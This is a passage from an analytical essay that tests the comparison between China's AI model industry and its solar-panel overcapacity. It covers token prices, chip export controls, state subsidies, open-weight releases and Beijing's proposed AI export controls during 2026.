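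The published innovations are stronger evidence than the narrow gap, which very successful distillation could also produce. Distillation also can't explain cheap inference. It may reduce a developer's research and training costs, but a distilled model needs as much computing per token as any other model of the same size and design.

### Chan's reading

Chan is probably the writer most closely associated with the comparison, but his version is broader and more cautious than many. His *New York Times* essay of May 2025 was titled "In the Future, China Will Be Dominant. The U.S. Will Be Irrelevant." Kaiser Kuo of the Sinica Podcast, who reviewed it the same day, doubted that Chan chose the title. In Kuo's summary, the essay describes a "virtuous cycle" in which progress in one high-tech industry speeds up progress in others, with examples from DeepSeek to BYD. Kuo largely agreed but warned against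 overstating how coherent or inevitable China's rise is.

Chan later explained his reasoning to Grace Shao in *What the U.S. Misreads About China’s Tech Rise with Kyle Chan*. He had wanted to show that DeepSeek was "just the tip of the iceberg" and correct the old idea of China as a maker of cheap, simple goods. He mainly argued that Chinese industries overlap. Cheaper and safer batteries made electric cars more competitive, demand from carmakers then improved the batteries, and both helped companies that make drones and robots. AI overlaps with all of these. This shared base of suppliers allowed Xiaomi, a phone maker, to move into cars.

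Chan also rejected the idea that the state directs all this. He described government support for AI start-ups as a "tailwind" and credited private entrepreneurs with much of the industry's energy.

His Brookings articles of March and April 2026 deal more directly with AI. He argues that American companies are racing to build the most capable models, while China's industry concentrates more on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into physical products such as cars and robots. Open weights help with adoption. He told the House committee that American companies earn far more from their models directly and that China's best models were still several months or more behind.

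He came closest to the comparison with earlier industries in the July podcast. He said Chinese models offer "something like 90%" of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost, which threatens companies that rely on fees to pay for enormous data centers. "In a way, we've seen this story before in other industries," he said, naming cars and consumer electronics, in which cheaper Chinese products had taken market share from American companies. His point was that customers switch to a cheaper alternative. He did not mention solar panels there, or argue that China was producing too many models and selling them below cost.

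### Stronger versions

The newsletter essay *Flooding the AI Frontier* presents AI as the next target of China's strategy of subsidizing manufacturers, letting them sell at a loss and driving foreign competitors out of business. Fortune reports that some commentators call the release of cheap Chinese models "dumping."

In March 2025, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan claimed that China wants to take the profit out of AI software because the country makes its money from hardware. The economic logic is sound, because when people use two products together, a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other. Free models should therefore help to sell robots, phones and cars.

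But DeepSeek and Moonshot don't sell robots, phones or cars. If Srinivasan is right, they are giving up income for the benefit of other companies, and someone would have to make them do it. The price cuts of 2024 also used cheap models to sell something else, but they needed no coordination because Alibaba and Baidu were promoting their own cloud services. That benefit is smaller abroad, where the platforms hosting Chinese open-weight models often take the profits, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

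A different argument concerns overcapacity in hardware rather than in language models. In *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage*, a January 2026 opinion article for Project Syndicate, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that surplus factories have made cars, drones and robots cheap, and that each one sold can collect data for training AI. More than 60% of the electric cars sold in China have driver-assistance features, often at no extra charge, and they record sensor data and how drivers react. Zhang sees the same pattern in drones and factory robots. At least 45 localities have announced industrial parks for drones, and China installs about 280,000 factory robots a year, half the world total.

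Zhang's argument depends on whether the data improves AI systems enough to matter. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues instead that censorship, political control and divisions within the bureaucracy reduce the quality of China's data and make it harder to share, and that the United States leads even in industrial and physical-world data.

Luong's *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, connects cheap hardware with cheap models. It builds on the commission's 2025 report, which described how advances in one Chinese industry lead to advances in neighboring ones. In the first loop, which is digital, companies release open models, other developers adapt them, and the improved versions attract more users. DeepSeek, for example, trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on R1's outputs and says the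 resulting model can outperform a small OpenAI model. In the second loop, which is physical, factories use small, cheap models for jobs such as quality inspection, and this work generates data that can improve the models. Luong argues that US export controls do little to slow the physical loop, because small models don't need the most advanced chips.

The digital loop works only as far as developers publish their improvements, because a company that gives away its weights can't see how people use the model on their own computers. A company that runs a closed model can see how its customers use it. The data in the physical loop belongs to individual factories, which may have no reason to share it. Luong quotes a founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, who described the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered." The successful factory she uses as an example, in Guangdong, saves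 about $140,000 a year, which shows that the technology is useful but not that the loop gives China a lasting lead.

### State support and domestic rivalry

China's central and local governments support AI. Some local authorities give start-ups compute vouchers, which pay for part of their time on shared chips, and others offer them office space and introductions to customers. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half. Because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, Beijing also subsidizes the use of models that are already cheap, much as it once subsidized buyers of electric cars.

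Through some of this support, local governments appear to have overbuilt data centers, as they had overbuilt solar factories, even while AI developers were short of advanced chips. Data centers in the three provinces with cheap electricity were running at 20 to 30% of capacity, according to a report that Luong cites.

None of this shows that Beijing planned the price war. David Lin, a former CIA analyst now at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes an industry of 5,100 companies caught in involution, undercutting one another's prices and poaching researchers, while more than 30 provincial governments finance rival companies. Anhui province, in its AI plan, cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments. Lin thinks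 companies released open-weight models because it was one of the few ways to survive in this market, and that no government order was necessary.

DeepSeek supports his case, since it initially avoided both outside investors and state money. Provincial spending complicates his case, because it is also state support, even if nobody in Beijing coordinates it. That makes AI look more like the early solar industry, in which city governments took the initiative, than like part of a national plan to ruin foreign competitors.

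In July 2025, as the campaign against involution was starting, Xi Jinping complained about the duplication, asking whether every province needed projects in AI and electric cars. He would have had little reason to object if he had wanted China to overproduce AI to destroy the profits of American software companies.

Beijing has nevertheless become more involved with the companies that succeed. In April 2026 regulators ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. By June DeepSeek was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion from a group led by a state-backed AI fund. Lin attributes DeepSeek's change of course mainly to its need for chips, which state-backed investors could help it obtain.

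## The comparison tested: prices, chips, profits and openness (2026)

Chan's point that customers switch to a cheaper product once it is good enough has held up well in 2026. The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites a study of 100 trillion tokens in which Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. By July 2026, open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter from November 9 to 15, their 29th week in a row in first place, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power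 the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses people who use ChatGPT or Doubao directly, companies that buy from a developer or cloud provider, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. People's Daily puts token use within China at more than 500 trillion a day, so a week of Chinese models' traffic on OpenRouter equals less than six hours of China's own use. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably care more about price than most buyers.

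Chinese models lead by volume more than by revenue. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in the month to August were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. A Chinese model priced at a fifth of an American one has to process five times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue.

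Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for website coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* notes that K3 cost less than American frontier models but more than the Chinese open models developers were used to.

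American developers responded by adjusting their pricing. By the end of August OpenAI had announced cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic had dropped a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated a new version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash one point below Luna on its capability index, and found that it cost 60% less per task even after OpenAI's cut. Luna therefore still cost 2.5 times as much per task as V4 Flash. Before the cut it cost 12.5 times as much, if its cost per task fell in line with its price.

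Liu credits Chinese competition for the cuts, and the timing fits. But the 80% cut also means that Luna's old price was at least five times its running cost, unless OpenAI now sells it at a loss or had just found a much cheaper way to run it. The foreign panel makers that went bankrupt in the first solar glut had no comparable margin to give up.

### Price rises in China

AI prices in China were rising before K3 appeared. The Wire China reported in May that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had each raised prices several times since late March, with Tencent raising some as much as fourfold. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, raised its subscription price by 30% in February, citing the cost of computing. ByteDance raised the price of its video generator, Seedance, three times in April.

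One reason was the spread of agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent keeps generating tokens as it works and often starts again after a mistake, whereas a chatbot stops after each answer. Poe Zhao, who writes the newsletter Hello China Tech, told The Wire China that agent use can raise the infrastructure cost per user by 10 to 100 times. Customers on fixed subscriptions pay nothing extra for that use. Alibaba offered programmers up to 90,000 requests a month for about 200 yuan ($28.50), but it released these subscriptions in small daily batches that sold out within minutes.

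The Wire China contrasts this with manufacturing, in which each additional unit costs less to make. This slightly overstates the difference, because more use spreads the cost of training over more tokens, and keeping chips busy lowers the cost of each token. The more important difference from solar is that Chinese AI companies ran short of capacity. Panel makers cut prices because their factories stood idle, whereas a company that rations its subscriptions has more demand than it can serve.

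Kotasthane and colleagues disagree, describing overcapacity in inference among Chinese cloud providers. But they also mention that these providers have faced pressure to raise prices, which is hard to reconcile with a general surplus. The most likely explanation is that China has too many data centers in remote provinces, such as the underused ones described in Luong's paper, and too few good chips overall.

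### What a task costs

DeepSeek kept its prices low. On April 24 it launched V4 Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens (the tokens a model generates), while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. Chan told The Wire China that DeepSeek may be an outlier. It makes only language models, and its founder's hedge fund still provided most of its money, so it was under less pressure from shareholders to make a profit.

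Chan also questioned whether the price of a token means much. "A token is not like a piece of furniture," he said, because a buyer can't judge its quality at a glance. Its worth depends on the work a company uses it for, and its cost depends on how efficiently the company uses it. The cost of a finished task is

$$C = p \times n \times a$$

where $p$ is the price per token, $n$ the number of tokens in one attempt and $a$ the average number of attempts.

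GPT-5.5's launch price was about 8.6 times V4 Pro's. Suppose a job takes GPT-5.5 a million output tokens and V4 Pro three million. The job then costs $30 with GPT-5.5 and $10.44 with V4 Pro, a ratio of only 2.9. If V4 Pro also has to repeat half of its jobs, its average cost rises to $15.66 and the ratio falls to 1.9. These token counts are hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out input tokens and the staff time spent finding failed attempts. The V4 Flash figure, by contrast, is a measured cost per task, so a cheap Chinese model can keep a cost advantage even when every token is counted.

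The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also generous to V4 Pro. MERICS's *China's AI competition strategy* describes V4's launch price as promotional, and Fortune (2026) reports that V4 performed at about the level of GPT-5.4, an earlier model.

Estimates from the bank UBS suggest that low prices are more than a promotion. Chinese developers often charge 10 to 20% of foreign API prices and still keep 20 to 40% of their revenue after paying to run the models, according to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. UBS estimates that leading Chinese providers use more than 70% of their AI chips' capacity, compared with 40 to 50% across the industry. Chinese models also tend to use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, and electricity and data centers cost less in China.

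If UBS is right, the API prices cover the cost of inference. But gross margin excludes research, training and salaries, so a developer with a 30% gross margin can still lose money. The discount on Chinese models also varies widely. Liu reports that in August Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, 44% of the $10 Anthropic charged for Sonnet 5.

### Chips and the distance to the frontier

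Solar companies could add factories almost at will, as long as a city or a bank would pay. Chinese AI developers can't add computing power as freely, because US export controls bar them from buying the most advanced chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

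Some developers get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad or distilling American models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes these as only a partial solution, which new American rules could close off. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3 and of using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand.

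The alternative is to use Chinese chips. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that Huawei's Ascend chips have about 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, which is no longer Nvidia's best chip. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run efficiently on the newer Ascend 950, and suggested in April that its costs could fall once Huawei sold the chip at scale later in the year. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that the Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash by December. Training a frontier model on Chinese chips is harder than running one. Graylin, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, calls the chip shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis," and lists the engineering time spent adapting models to Chinese chips among its drawbacks.

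Even so, Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

A three-month delay would hardly matter to someone buying solar panels, but in AI it matters both to customers who need the best model and to prices, because older capabilities become cheap so quickly. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or 92%. Solar module prices took 15 years, from 2004 to 2019, to fall by about as much.

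At Epoch's rate, costs nearly halve every three months, so an 8.6-fold price advantage equals about ten months of the general decline. The estimate isn't specific to Chinese models, and OpenAI's price cut for Luna suggests that American developers' costs are falling too. Chinese developers therefore have to keep cutting costs just to preserve their discount.

### Who gets paid

Unlike a carmaker, which is paid by each customer it wins, a developer that publishes its model's weights may earn nothing from a user, because anyone with enough chips can host the model. ChinaTalk estimates that running Kimi K3 takes roughly a dozen chips and a couple of million dollars. Most companies would rather pay a host, such as the American firms Groq and Fireworks, and Shao and Graylin cite this as evidence that open models make money. But customers' payments to Groq aren't revenue for Moonshot, Kimi K3's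 developer. Moonshot benefits because foreign hosts supply the chips it lacks, which lets its model reach more users than it could serve itself.

Chinese developers hope to earn money later by selling cloud and support services to companies that build on their models, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. This already works for Alibaba, whose cloud revenue in the quarter to September 2025 was 34% higher than a year earlier. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, says that companies with their own clouds can profit from open models, but companies that only develop models struggle to do so. Similarly, in the solar industry, Sungrow makes money on inverters while the panel makers lose money.

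Tariffs can't stop downloads, and as of October the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Zhou Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The country relied instead on bans in government purchasing, technical defenses against distillation and competition from American open models.

In trade law, dumping means exporting goods for less than they sell for at home or less than they cost to make. That charge doesn't fit paid access well if UBS's margin figures are right. It also doesn't fit free downloads well, because another copy of the published weights costs almost nothing to make. The charge is stronger when development costs are counted. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026, and free downloads recover none of that directly.

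Their explanation of how China can afford this resembles what happened in solar. Capital controls keep household savings in state-dominated banks, so favored industries can borrow cheaply, and too many companies then enter. By early 2026, developers had registered 820 language models with the Chinese authorities.

Shao and Graylin reply that American chip controls forced Chinese developers to work efficiently, and that publishing their weights let them leave much of the inference to foreign cloud companies. Kotasthane and colleagues accept that the controls encouraged efficiency but doubt that they explain why the developers publish their weights. Alibaba has the most computing power in China yet publishes the most models, and Meta published its weights without facing any export controls. This is a strong objection, and the chip shortage explains the low cost of running Chinese models better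 than it explains their free release.

If models become a commodity, profits should move to other parts of the AI industry. Rhodium Group divides the industry into eight layers: raw materials, energy, chips, cloud computing, models, networks, devices and applications. It argues that policymakers focus too narrowly on chips, cloud and models to see which layers will become commodities and where profits will last. Companies already send routine tasks to cheap open-weight models and pay for frontier models only for complex work, so models for routine tasks are the closest to becoming a commodity.

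According to Rhodium, China is strongest in materials such as magnets and batteries, and in devices such as robots. It can profit from these only if foreign markets stay open, and restrictions on Chinese connected devices could leave its factories without enough customers. The overcapacity and trade barriers seen in solar panels and cars are therefore more likely to recur in robots than in language models.

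Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, expects the profits to come from the software around the model, which controls what an agent can see, remember and do. OpenAI and Anthropic are building that software and tying it closely to their models. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that Chinese companies may find this software harder to sell abroad, because customers have to trust an agent with their passwords and let it act for them.

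### Whether the models stay open

Chinese models spread abroad largely because anyone may download them, and Beijing could stop that. In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source.

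Several American writers expect the openness to end. Hsu, in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, writes that it "was always temporary." Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thinks the most powerful Chinese models probably won't stay free to download. Developers might also close their models without an order from Beijing. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in 2024 that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that the companies with a reason to publish were those that had fallen behind.

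Kotasthane and colleagues, writing for the Takshashila Institution in India, forecast gradual restrictions from about late 2028. They think three things have to happen first. The Chinese industry must shrink to five to eight large companies, few enough for Beijing to coordinate. Foreign customers must come to depend on Chinese cloud services too heavily to leave easily. American developers must have lost most of their power to charge high prices, with open models from other countries keeping prices down, so that further Chinese releases would add little. Only the first is well under way.

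They also use solar as evidence against an early closure. China never restricted panel exports, because that would have handed the market to others and idled its own factories. But a panel keeps working whatever its maker does next, while AI customers need updates and support. That need makes them easier to lock in, but also gives them more reason to leave if the supply looks unreliable.

Beijing moved sooner than this forecast predicted, but less drastically. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan Ho-him, 2026) reports that the controls could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. But the proposal exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, as well as technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks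 tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). New open-source releases would get automatic licenses, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

The same draft covers 12 solar technologies, including methods for making polysilicon and advanced cells, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). In both industries, Beijing wants to keep selling the product while controlling the technology behind it. Separating the two is harder in AI, because a company that publishes its model's weights gives others the means to provide the service, which is closer to exporting a production line than exporting solar panels.

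Chinese developers have so far kept releasing their models. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published that model's weights in early November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the proposed threshold. Public comments on the draft closed on November 15, and Beijing had apparently not issued final rules by early December.
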